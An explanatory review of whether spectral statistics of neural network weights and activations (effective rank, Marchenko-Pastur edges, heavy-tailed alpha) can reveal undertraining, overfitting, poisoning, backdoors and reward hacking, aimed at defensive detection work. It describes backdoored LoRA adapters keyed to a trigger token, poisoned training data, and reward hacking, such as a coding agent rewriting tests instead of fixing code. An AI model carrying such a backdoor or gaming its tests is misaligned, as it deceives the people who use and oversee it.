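# Can spectral statistics of weights and activations reveal hidden training faults?

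## Spectra, ranks and the training faults they are meant to reveal

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of the numbers that training adjusts are in the layers' weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. An input such as an image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result, a list of activations, to the next layer. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with each input.

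Developers normally test a network on examples whose correct answers they know. This requires labelled data, which may be scarce, and misses any fault that appears only on untested inputs. In spectral analysis, an examiner instead computes a few statistics of the weight matrices or activations and checks whether they resemble those of a soundly trained network.

### From matrices to spectra

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. If the matrix multiplies every vector of length one, the results form an ellipsoid, and the singular values are half the lengths of its axes. A matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 1 triples lengths along one direction, doubles them along a second and leaves them unchanged along a third. A layer responds mainly to a single pattern in its input when its weight matrix has one dominant singular value, and about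 equally to many patterns when it has many similar ones.

Much of the literature works with covariance eigenvalues instead. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/m, where W is a weight matrix with m rows. These are the squared singular values of W divided by m, so they carry the same information, but squaring makes the large values stand out more. For activations, the examiner runs many inputs through the network, stacks the activations for each input as rows of a matrix and subtracts the average row. The covariance eigenvalues then measure how much the activations vary along each of their main directions. The word "spectrum" covers both singular values and covariance eigenvalues. Studies often read spectra using the Marchenko-Pastur law, which predicts the eigenvalues of a purely random matrix, and the tail exponent, which describes how quickly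 the largest eigenvalues become rarer as their size increases.

Spectra have a practical advantage over raw weights. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, but it scrambles an entry-by-entry comparison of two networks. The singular values stay the same, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which describes a US intelligence research programme on hidden model tampering. They add that the weights of an image-processing layer often have more than two dimensions, so the examiner must first flatten them into a matrix, and different ways of flattening give different eigenvalues.

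### Three ways to summarize a spectrum

The textbook rank of a matrix counts its nonzero singular values. This is nearly useless for trained networks, because Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, point out that rounding error alone can change the count dramatically. Researchers therefore use softer measures. With the singular values in descending order, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the three that matter most here are:

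- Stable rank: the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.
- Effective rank: divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ, compute the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and take its exponential.
- Top share: σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values.

For a matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the stable rank is 14/9, or about 1.56. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The entropy of these shares is about 1.01, and the effective rank is e raised to that power, or about 2.75. The top share is 0.5.

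| Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 1.02 | 1.76 | 0.83 |

When the nonzero singular values are all equal, both soft ranks equal the ordinary rank. The two soft ranks differ once one value dominates. In the last row, the two small values add almost nothing to the stable rank because it uses squared singular values, but they still noticeably increase the effective rank.

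Multiplying the whole matrix by ten changes none of the three, because they describe the shape of the spectrum and not its size. Researchers measure size with norms such as the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values (about 3.74 for singular values of 3, 2 and 1).

Papers use the name "effective rank" for different formulas. Loftus and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) apply the entropy formula to covariance eigenvalues, which gives 2.29 for the same matrix where singular values give 2.75. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses singular values but omits the exponential, which gives 1.01. Some authors also divide by the largest possible value to compare layers of different widths. A threshold from one paper therefore cannot be applied to another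 paper's values unless both use the same formula.

### Five faults and the traces they might leave

Undertraining means that training stopped, or stalled in some layers, before the network had learned all it could from its data. Weights start out random, so an undertrained layer should still look close to random, with a flat spectrum and a high rank. The thesis supports this premise with experiments on image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling, in which the effective rank of nearly all the networks' weight matrices fell during training. But a low rank does not prove that training is complete. Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks weights at every step, also lowered the rank, so the rank partly reflects the training settings.

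Overfitting is the opposite failure: the network fits its training examples well but does poorly on new ones because it has memorized particulars. In the extreme case, the training labels are assigned at random, so the network can fit them only by memorizing. Memorizing thousands of unrelated facts should require many directions in weight space, and the thesis did find higher-rank weights after training on random labels than on true ones. A high rank is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean that a network has learned too little or that it has memorized too much. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, interpret a high stable rank as a sign both that a layer remains close to random and that it has spare capacity for memorization.

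Even the direction of the effect is unreliable. Loftus trained small image classifiers on real and on shuffled labels and computed effective rank as a fraction of its maximum. In the first layer of one network, this fraction was 0.72 before training, 0.61 after training on real labels and 0.47 after training on shuffled ones, so memorization lowered the rank more than real learning did. In a late layer of another network, real learning lowered it more, from 0.985 to 0.691, compared with 0.933 after training on shuffled labels. Loftus used the same formula throughout, so a difference in definition cannot explain the reversal, and an examiner has to know which layer to look at. Prakash and Martin (2026) propose a more specific candidate trace in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix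 and look for eigenvalues too large for a random matrix.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training examples so that the trained model misbehaves, either in general or only on chosen inputs. The activations are the most likely place to find a trace of it. If a batch of aeroplane pictures is labelled "bird", the network has to use some feature to group them with the real birds, and that feature sets them apart within the class. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) measured this on a standard image dataset. Adding mislabelled planes to the birds raised the top singular value of the class's activations from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

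Those planes also carried a small planted mark, which makes them an example of a backdoor. A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The US standards institute NIST (2025), which also calls backdoors "trojans", adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would notice. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but those with access to the model can also edit its weights directly. Ordinary test accuracy stays high either way, so a check that needs no trigger would be useful.

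The case that a training fault leaves a trace in the weights is clearest for LoRA adapters, small low-rank weight changes that people train and share separately from the large model they modify. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) argues that a backdoor is often a very simple rule, such as printing "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. If such a rule dominates the adapter, it should concentrate the weight change in a few directions, giving a high top share and low entropy. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared this hypothesis with two others, that backdoor training produces a larger change overall or an imbalance between the adapter's two matrices. It found that simple measures of size separated its clean and backdoored adapters perfectly, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found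 size to be the weakest of their signals. The trace a backdoor leaves may therefore depend on how the attacker trained it.

Reward hacking occurs when a model trained with rewards scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals, which reward the wrong behaviour, from leaky environments, where bugs let the model bypass the task, and notes that the two overlap. Language-model agents often exploit the grading itself, which is the focus of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). A typical case is a coding agent that rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program.

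The theoretical case for a spectral trace is weakest for reward hacking. A shortcut that earns reward on many tasks might dominate the weight change much as a backdoor rule does, but so might a useful habit that is rewarded as widely. Reward hacking is often successful optimization of exactly what the developers specified, so there may be no leftover randomness, memorized noise or group of corrupted examples to detect in the spectrum.

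### What "label-free" can mean

Papers on spectral detection often advertise that they need no labels or no data. The phrase covers very different demands on the examiner.

The strictest version uses only the weights of one model. Prakash and Martin's shuffling test works this way, as does WeightWatcher, the open-source tool that Preen and Smith used. With no second model for comparison, the examiner needs an absolute standard, which may be theoretical, such as the random-matrix prediction, or a rule of thumb. One such rule, from the theory behind WeightWatcher, is that a tail exponent between 2 and 4 is healthy, a higher one suggests undertraining and a lower one suggests overfitting.

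A trusted reference model makes the task easier. Subtracting the original model's weights from those of its fine-tuned descendant leaves only the weight change from the later training. Reese and colleagues report that backdoor detection became significantly easier when all the models under test descended from a single source, and the TrojAI organizers trained models from scratch where they could, partly to keep the problem hard. A few fine-tunes known to be clean also help, because they show how large and how concentrated a harmless change tends to be. The method requires a sound original model, since a backdoor already present in it cancels out in the subtraction.

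Measuring activations requires inputs, but not always labels. Garrido and colleagues estimate the effective rank of a network's outputs from 25,600 training images without using labels, and warn that the estimate is useful only for comparing runs of the same training method. Tran and colleagues' method needs the suspect training set, the class labels supplied with it, and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, but it doesn't require knowing which examples are poisoned.

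The most demanding version requires a collection of models already labeled good or bad. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues inspect each new adapter from its weights alone, but they built their detector using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each family of base model. NIST notes that one well-known detector of this type requires users to train thousands of stand-in models first. Such a method is label-free only for the model under test. It learns the differences between two particular collections, and an attack unlike those in the poisoned collection may not show them. TrojAI's organizers tested this weakness by releasing fewer example models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned.

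### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A detector usually gives each model a score, and the examiner flags every model that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of faulty models that get flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of sound models that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a random faulty model scores higher than a random sound one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

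TrojAI first ranked competitors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. It switched to AUC because teams were focusing on adjusting their stated probabilities instead of distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones. One detector built on weight statistics then achieved AUCs between 0.72 and 0.99 across seven rounds. An AUC of 0.72 means that, given a random trojaned model and a random clean one, the detector rates the clean one as more suspicious more than a quarter of the time.

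AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. Preen and Smith, who study attacks that guess whether a given record was in a model's training data, therefore report both the attack's AUC and its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.001. The choice of metric affected which spectral measure looked useful, because stable rank tracked the AUC while a norm-based relative of the tail exponent tracked the true positive rate.

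A low false positive rate matters because most models are presumably sound. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 models are faulty, and that a detector flags 90% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 90 faulty models and 495 sound ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models are faulty. Catching all 100 faulty models would raise that share to only 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 90%.

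This problem is easy to miss in benchmarks with equal numbers of good and bad models, where the same detector would be right about 95% of the models it flags. It is also easy to miss in small test sets. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. That is a strong result, but 150 clean adapters without a false alarm are statistically compatible with a false positive rate of about 2%. At that rate, if 1% of adapters were poisoned, two out of three alarms would be false even if the detector never missed a backdoor.

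## Undertrained layers: comparing weight spectra with random matrices

A layer whose weight spectrum still looks random may be undertrained. To test for this, researchers need to know what a random spectrum looks like and how strong a learned pattern must be to stand out from it. Random matrix theory gives precise answers to both questions when the matrix entries are independent. No comparable theory exists for the spectra of well-trained layers, so researchers fit a curve to them and interpret the result with rules of thumb.

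### The spectrum of pure noise

Take a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. The M eigenvalues of WᵀW/N then average about 1. With vastly more rows than columns, they would all be close to 1. With fewer rows, unrelated columns correlate a little by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues up and others down. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the resulting spread for large matrices. Writing y for M/N, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, give its density as

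f(λ) = √((b − λ)(λ − a)) / (2πyλ), with a = (1 − √y)² and b = (1 + √y)².

The density is zero below the lower edge a and above the upper edge b. If the entries have variance σ² instead of 1, both edges scale by σ².

For a matrix with 2000 rows and 1000 columns, y is 0.5 and √y is about 0.707. The lower edge is 0.293², or 0.086, and the upper edge is 1.707², or 2.914. The largest eigenvalue is therefore about 34 times the smallest, even though the matrix contains only noise.

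These edges are exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the upper edge, following the Tracy–Widom distribution. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) puts the size of the fluctuations on the order of M^(−2/3) for a matrix with M columns, which is 0.01 for 1000 columns and about 0.05 for 100. In the example, an eigenvalue of 2.92 could easily be noise, but one of 3.0 almost certainly isn't.

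Getting the variance wrong can cause a larger error. The examiner has to estimate the variance of a trained layer's random part from a matrix that also contains what the layer has learned. An estimate 10% too high would move the upper edge from 2.91 to 3.21 and hide a real outlier at 3.1.

### How strong a pattern must be to show

If training adds one pattern to the noise, the rows of the matrix vary more along one direction than along the others. With unit-variance noise, the total variance in that direction is 1 + θ, where θ is the excess. In 2005, the mathematicians Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché identified a sharp threshold for θ. In a large matrix, an outlier eigenvalue appears only if θ is greater than √y, and it appears at (1 + θ)(1 + y/θ). Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the upper edge, where it would be without the pattern.

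For the 2000 by 1000 matrix, the threshold is 0.707:

| Excess variance θ | Largest eigenvalue | Visible outlier? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2.91 (the edge) | No |
| 1 | about 3.00 | Yes, barely |
| 2 | about 3.75 | Yes |
| 5 | about 6.60 | Yes |

The test is sensitive to concentrated patterns. An excess variance of 2 in one direction produces a clear outlier, even though it raises the total variance over 1000 directions by only 0.2%. If training spread the same excess evenly over ten directions, each would receive 0.2 and none would produce an outlier. The absence of outliers therefore rules out a strong pattern in any single direction, but the layer may still have learned weaker patterns.

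### Trained layers remain mostly random

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared real networks with these predictions. Their main example was a small image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They also analysed larger published classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19.

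Before training, the singular values of the small network's second hidden layer matched the Marchenko-Pastur law. After training, most still followed a slightly adjusted version of the law, but a few were larger than any in the random matrix. The adjusted law has free parameters, so a good fit is weak evidence on its own. Thamm and colleagues therefore added checks that depend less on the overall shape of the spectrum.

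One check used the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, two neighbours are rarely very close together, and after rescaling the gaps follow a known distribution. Thamm and colleagues tested 22 trained layers and could not reject this distribution in any of them at the usual 5% level. Another check used the singular vectors, the directions that belong to the singular values. In a random matrix, the entries of each vector follow a bell curve. Most vectors in the trained layers passed this test, but those with the largest singular values did not. The researchers concluded that learned information is mainly in those few directions.

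When the researchers changed the training so that the weights moved far from their starting values, the vectors with the smallest singular values also stopped looking random. The same group's later paper, *Small singular values matter* (2025), studied transformers, the architecture behind language models. Someone who examines only the largest singular values may therefore miss part of what a layer has learned.

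Thamm and colleagues also trained a network that this kind of test would wrongly flag as undertrained. They rescaled its outputs and training loss so that the weights barely moved, a regime called lazy learning. The spectrum of the second hidden layer hardly changed, yet the network classified 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.2% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Restoring that layer's initial weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%. The layer had therefore learned something useful, but the change was too small relative to the noise to appear in its spectrum.

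Subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones made the learning visible as large singular values whose vectors were clearly not random. This requires a saved copy of the initial weights, which developers can keep but outsiders seldom have. It also can't help in a more basic case that Thamm and colleagues describe. If the rule to be learned is itself a random matrix, a network can learn it perfectly and still have a perfectly random spectrum.

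### Heavy tails and the WeightWatcher procedure

In large, well-trained networks, the top of the spectrum often looks like a long, continuous tail instead of a few isolated outliers. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization on this observation. Regularization is anything that discourages overfitting, and "self-regularization" is the idea that ordinary training does some of this without an added penalty.

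Preen and Smith summarize the theory as six phases. A layer starts out resembling a random matrix, then shows small deviations at the edge of its spectrum, then distinct outliers. Next the random bulk itself begins to decay, and a heavy tail takes over. If the process goes too far, the rank collapses and the layer loses most of its information. Training with smaller batches usually moves layers further through these phases. The theory mainly describes what researchers have observed in trained networks. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) notes that nobody fully understands why standard training produces heavy tails.

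To place a layer in this sequence, Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to its largest eigenvalues. Above some starting point, the density is taken to be proportional to λ^(−α), where α is the tail exponent, alpha. If alpha is 2, eigenvalues twice as large are a quarter as dense. If alpha is 6, they are 1/64 as dense, so the tail dies out quickly. Their WeightWatcher tool automates the procedure for each weight matrix:

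1. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N.
2. Try different eigenvalues as the start of the tail. For each, estimate alpha from the eigenvalues at or above it and compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of those eigenvalues and the fitted one.
3. Keep the start that gives the smallest distance, and report its alpha.
4. Flag the layer if alpha lies outside the recommended range.

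The estimate in step 2 is the value of alpha that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. For n eigenvalues in a tail that starts at λmin, it is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin).

For example, an unrealistically short tail starting at 1 might have eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8. Their natural logarithms are 0, 0.405, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which sum to 4.564. Alpha is therefore 1 + 5/4.564, or about 2.1.

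Users often average alpha over all layers to score a whole model. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) and *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) disagree on whether such scores track test accuracy. Finding an undertrained layer is a narrower task, because it involves comparing each layer with a standard or with the other layers of the same network.

### What counts as a healthy alpha

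Researchers agree that a high alpha suggests undertraining and an alpha below 2 suggests overfitting, but they disagree about the upper limit of the healthy range. Preen and Smith put it at 4, while Martin and Hinrichs put it at 6, so a layer with an alpha of 5 counts as undertrained under the first limit but not the second. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) treats its upper limit of 5 or 6 as loose, because it depends on the shape of the matrix, but treats the lower limit of 2 as a hard cutoff.

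The measurement is also least informative at the upper limit. Martin and Hinrichs generated random matrices with known heavy tails and found that a fitted alpha above 6 gave little information about the true value, because such a steep tail contains so few eigenvalues. An examiner therefore can't conclude that a layer with an alpha of 12 is less trained than one with an alpha of 8.

Martin and Hinrichs report that alpha falls between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks. In a sound model with 200 weight matrices, the rule would therefore flag the 20 to 40 outside that range. Some of those layers may really be undertrained, since a model can work well with a few undertrained layers, but a flag alone can't justify rejecting a model.

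Martin and Hinrichs illustrate the method with two open language models, Falcon-40b and Llama-65b. Every layer in Falcon had an alpha between 2 and 6, while many layers in Llama were above 6 and a few were below 2. They argue that some Llama layers learned too little and overloaded others, which had to compensate. They tested this by restricting which weights could change in a small network, and the layer that had to compensate developed an alpha below 2. The experiment supports their explanation, but it doesn't establish that the layers outside the 2 to 6 range made Llama worse. Comparing the two models doesn't establish this either, because they also differ in size and training data.

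*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a case in which a model had healthy alphas but learned poorly. It compared standard language models with versions that replaced the usual normalization step with a function that bounds the activations. In one comparison, with 118 million tokens (words or word pieces) of training text, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had an alpha below 6, against 63.6% of the standard model's. An examiner using alpha alone would have judged the standard model to be the undertrained one, but the modified model's loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher. The paper's explanation is that bounding the activations gave the weights more structure but slowed learning when data was plentiful.

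### The argument for an alpha of 2

Much of the literature treats an alpha of 2 as both the ideal value and the lower limit. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) restates the claim that well-trained layers often have an alpha near 2, and stresses that the best alpha is not simply the smallest. *SETOL* ("semi-empirical theory of learning") is the most detailed attempt to explain why.

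If a power-law tail with an alpha of 2 or less continued forever, the average eigenvalue would be infinite. The average eigenvalue of WᵀW/N equals the average squared entry of W, so a few enormous eigenvalues would dominate the overall size of the layer. Martin and Hinrichs infer that such a layer is atypical, meaning that it reflects its particular training sample too closely to represent new data. They describe 2 as the point where the variance of the eigenvalues becomes infinite, but for this density the variance already diverges at 3, and the mean diverges at 2. A real matrix has a finite number of finite eigenvalues, so this argument is an analogy with an idealized distribution.

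The other part is a calculation borrowed from statistical physics. Martin and Hinrichs treat the trained layer as a "teacher" and consider all the "student" matrices whose spectra have the same general form. They define the layer's quality through the average overlap between the students and the teacher. This quality is meant to estimate how much the layer contributes to accuracy on new data. To make the calculation tractable, they assume that everything that generalizes lies in the directions of the tail. They also assume that the tail eigenvalues multiply to 1, as 0.25, 1 and 4 do. Quality then becomes a sum with one term for each tail eigenvalue.

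Martin and Hinrichs conjecture that the ideal value of alpha is 2. They base this on measurements and say explicitly that their theory does not require this value for the best model quality. They compared the start of the tail in the power-law fit with the point above which the eigenvalues multiply to 1. In a small three-layer network and in many published models, the two agreed best when alpha was close to 2. In the small network, accuracy began to degrade once alpha moved past that value.

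The agreement is interesting because the two conditions are mathematically different. Multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves alpha unchanged but changes the product of the eigenvalues, so the second condition depends on how the examiner normalizes the weights. Martin and Hinrichs also found that the second condition often held fairly well when alpha was below 2, so it doesn't cleanly separate ideal layers from overfitted ones.

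### Weak points of the fit

All these readings depend on a reliable estimate of alpha, but the estimate is sensitive to choices unrelated to training. In the five-value example, starting the tail at 2 instead of 1 raises alpha from 2.1 to 2.4. Replacing the top eigenvalue of 8 with 20 lowers alpha to 1.9, which changes the layer's reading from nearly ideal to overfitted.

The estimate of alpha also depends on the formula. Hu and colleagues use the Hill estimator, a similar formula that compares the k largest eigenvalues with the next largest, which it leaves out of the count. The same five numbers then give 1 + 4/4.564, or about 1.9. The two formulas converge as the tail includes more eigenvalues, but many tails include only a few. For independent data, the standard error of alpha is roughly (α − 1)/√n. At an alpha of 2.1, that is about 0.5 for five values and 0.11 for a hundred. Eigenvalues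 are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

Choosing the start of the tail by the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance leaves less to judgment, but it doesn't always give a clear answer. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer of VGG19 in which two different starts fit almost equally well but give visibly different slopes. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes layers with very low alphas in which the whole spectrum had become so heavy-tailed that no separate tail remained to fit reliably. A few abnormally large weights can also produce large eigenvalues that reflect no learned structure. Tests on shuffled weights are meant to detect these eigenvalues.

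The tails may not follow a power law at all. Thamm and colleagues tested eight layers from four networks, checking whether a power law was plausible for each tail and whether a truncated power law, which falls off faster at the end, fitted better. They rejected the plain power law in six of the eight layers. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that researchers who find no power law have probably not estimated the start of the tail and alpha together. That doesn't seem to explain this result, because Thamm and colleagues fitted a separate start for each layer with the same software package that WeightWatcher uses. Martin and Hinrichs also accept that a truncated power law sometimes fits better.

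All eight rejected fits still gave alphas between 2.07 and 3.02, inside every published healthy range. One of them, 2.51, came from a network that classified all of its training images correctly but only 55.4% of new ones. An examiner who reads only alpha would see no problem with either the fit or the network. Thamm and colleagues conclude that alpha is a heuristic for comparing spectra, not a genuine property of the tail. It can still be useful as a heuristic, but its thresholds need experimental support, because power-law theory can't justify them.

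### Bias from the shape of the matrix

Hu and colleagues found that a layer's shape biases comparisons between layers of the same network. The Marchenko-Pastur edges depend on the ratio of rows to columns. With unit variance, they are 0 and 4 for a square matrix, but about 0.31 and 2.08 for a 512 by 100 matrix, the size of the last layer in some common image classifiers. The narrower spectrum looks less heavy-tailed and gives a higher alpha, so a long, thin layer can appear undertrained because of its shape. A 512 by 100 layer also has at most 100 eigenvalues, which makes the fit noisier.

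The bias appeared in tests on ResNet-34 and VGG-19 image classifiers with freshly initialized weights. Every layer was equally untrained, so all of them should have had about the same alpha, but the standard method gave some layers much higher values than others. Widening the networks also raised the alpha of the final layer.

The proposed remedy, FARMS, cuts each weight matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, usually square, and fits alpha to the pooled eigenvalues of the blocks. With FARMS, the untrained layers received nearly identical alpha values, and widening the network no longer changed them. Because the right answer was known in advance, this is strong evidence that the bias is real and that FARMS removes most of it.

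No one knows the right answer for trained networks, so the evidence is indirect. Hu and colleagues used alpha to set each layer's learning rate, giving larger updates to layers that looked undertrained. Replacing the standard estimate of alpha with theirs raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier from 79.03% to 79.35%, with similarly small gains on three other networks. They also used alpha to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of the language model LLaMA-13B, deleting more from layers with lighter tails. With 70% of the weights deleted by the simplest method, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 2,029 to 414, but a model with either score is useless. With the strongest deletion method, it fell only from 13.29 to 13.06.

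These results suggest that the corrected alpha contains some information about which layers have learned less, but they don't show how often it correctly identifies an undertrained layer. The correction also adds settings, such as block size, that can affect the result. In one experiment on the smaller LLaMA-7B, perplexity was 79.4 with blocks of 2,000 by 2,000 and 95.9 with blocks of 500 by 500, compared with 96.0 without any correction.

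### Using the spectrum to decide when to stop training

If alpha falls as a layer learns, developers could watch it during training and stop when the spectrum settles. They normally decide when to stop by using a validation set, labelled data kept out of training. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule that needs no validation set.

He and colleagues trained three small transformers to translate English into Chinese, two with about 9.6 million parameters and one with 19.2 million. Each trained for 205 epochs, or passes through the data. A transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different words, uses three matrices called query, key and value. After comparing these matrices across layers, the researchers chose to monitor the value matrix in the first layer of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence,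 because it had the most pronounced heavy tail and its fits changed most smoothly.

Alpha was high and erratic early in training, settled at about 2.5 for a long stretch, then rose somewhat late in training as the tail became lighter. In the largest model, it was 9.92 after the first epoch, 2.44 after epoch 50 and 3.13 after epoch 200. Heavy-tail theory predicts the initial fall as a layer leaves its random state. The later rise makes alpha harder to use as a gauge, because a moderately high value can come from either an early or a late stage of training.

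The stopping rule uses the quality of the power-law fit instead of alpha. He and colleagues fixed the start of the tail at 0.1, computed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance at each epoch they analysed, and compared it with a threshold of 2/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail and the 2 comes from simulations. The rule is to stop at the epoch where the distance is furthest below the threshold.

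| Model | Parameters | Stopping epoch | Loss at stop | Loss at epoch 205 | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 9.60 million | 100 | 2.381 | 2.347 | 1.5% |
| T2 | 9.62 million | 100 | 2.436 | 2.403 | 1.4% |
| T3 | 19.20 million | 50 | 2.104 | 2.025 | 3.9% |

The rule would have cut training by about half for the two smaller models and three quarters for the largest, with slightly higher validation loss. That is useful if computing time is scarce. But all three models had a lower loss at the end of training than at the recommended stop, so by this measure the rule would have stopped them while they were still undertrained, the largest most of all. The lower final losses also mean that the experiment could not test whether the rule prevents overfitting, which is the usual reason for stopping early.

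The exact stopping points are also uncertain. He and colleagues analysed the fits at epochs 1 to 55 and then in short stretches starting at epochs 100, 150 and 200, so the maximum for the two smaller models may lie between epochs 55 and 100. A developer who applied the rule during training would have to continue past the maximum to recognize it, which would reduce the saving.

Another problem is that the threshold depends on the length of the tail. It is 0.2 for a tail of 100 eigenvalues and 0.4 for a tail of 25. For data that follow a power law, the measured distance grows at the same rate as the tail gets shorter, so the difference between the threshold and the distance tends to grow too. The indicator can therefore rise because fewer eigenvalues exceed 0.1, even if the fit has not improved. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to hold the tail length constant and compare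 the rule with a simple alternative. For example, always stopping at epoch 100 would have given identical results for two of these three models.

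## Whether weight spectra predict generalization

Generalization is a network's performance on data outside its training set. If a statistic of the weights could predict it, an examiner could judge a downloaded model without any test data. Claiming that weights predict generalization goes further than claiming they reveal an undertrained layer, because it concerns how well the whole model works.

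Most studies compute a statistic for many existing models and check whether it ranks them in the same order as test accuracy does. A few instead change the weights on purpose and check whether the statistic and accuracy change together. A statistic can rank existing models well without a direct link to accuracy, because another factor, such as the amount of training data, may affect both. The ranking can then fail on models that differ in something other than that factor.

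### Rankings of existing models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, analysed hundreds of published image and language models. They trained none of the models and took the test accuracies from published reports. Their main statistic, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's tail exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results over the layers. Lower values should mean better models.

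In a series of 19 ResNet image classifiers, weighted alpha ordered about 94% of all pairs of models correctly. Two simple measures of weight size ordered about 90% correctly, so most of the success did not depend on alpha. In a series of six VGG classifiers, the largest eigenvalues alone did as well as weighted alpha.

Weighted alpha ranked two OpenAI language models in the wrong order. GPT and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers, but GPT-2 small was trained on more and better data. Weighted alpha was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small, and a lower value is supposed to indicate a better model. GPT's value was low because many of its layers had unusually small largest eigenvalues. Plain alpha correctly indicated that GPT was the worse model, since many of its layers had very high alphas. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend plain alpha for spotting poorly trained models and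 weighted alpha for ranking good ones, and they advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

Published models differ in many ways at once, which makes such correlations hard to interpret. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, systematically varying common training settings. They compared more than 40 proposed measures of generalization and found that some, surprisingly, failed. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a later contest to find better measures, explains this design by noting that a training setting can affect both a measure and generalization, and so create a correlation between them.

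Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found such a distortion among about 150 models from the contest. Within each group of equal depth, models with a lower average alpha tended to be more accurate, as the theory predicts. For one of the two contest tasks, the trend reversed when they pooled the groups. Suppose two shallow networks have alphas of 3.0 and 2.8 and accuracies of 80% and 82%, while two deep ones have alphas of 4.0 and 3.8 and accuracies of 90% and 92%. At each depth, the network with the lower alpha is more accurate, but across all four, accuracy tends to rise with alpha. An examiner who receives a single model of an unfamiliar design doesn't know which group to compare it with.

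In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), Yang, Theisen and colleagues ran the largest controlled test on language. They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of training text, the learning rate, and the networks' width and depth. They then compared 28 measures with the BLEU score, which rates a translation by its overlap with human ones. Measures of the spectrum's shape, such as the tail exponent, generally correlated with the BLEU score, while norms mostly correlated with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training and test data.

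The distinction matters because a small gap doesn't imply a good model. A model with 1% training error and a 4-point gap has 5% test error, while one with 10% training error and a 2-point gap has 12%. A measure that ranked models perfectly by gap would rank the worse one higher.

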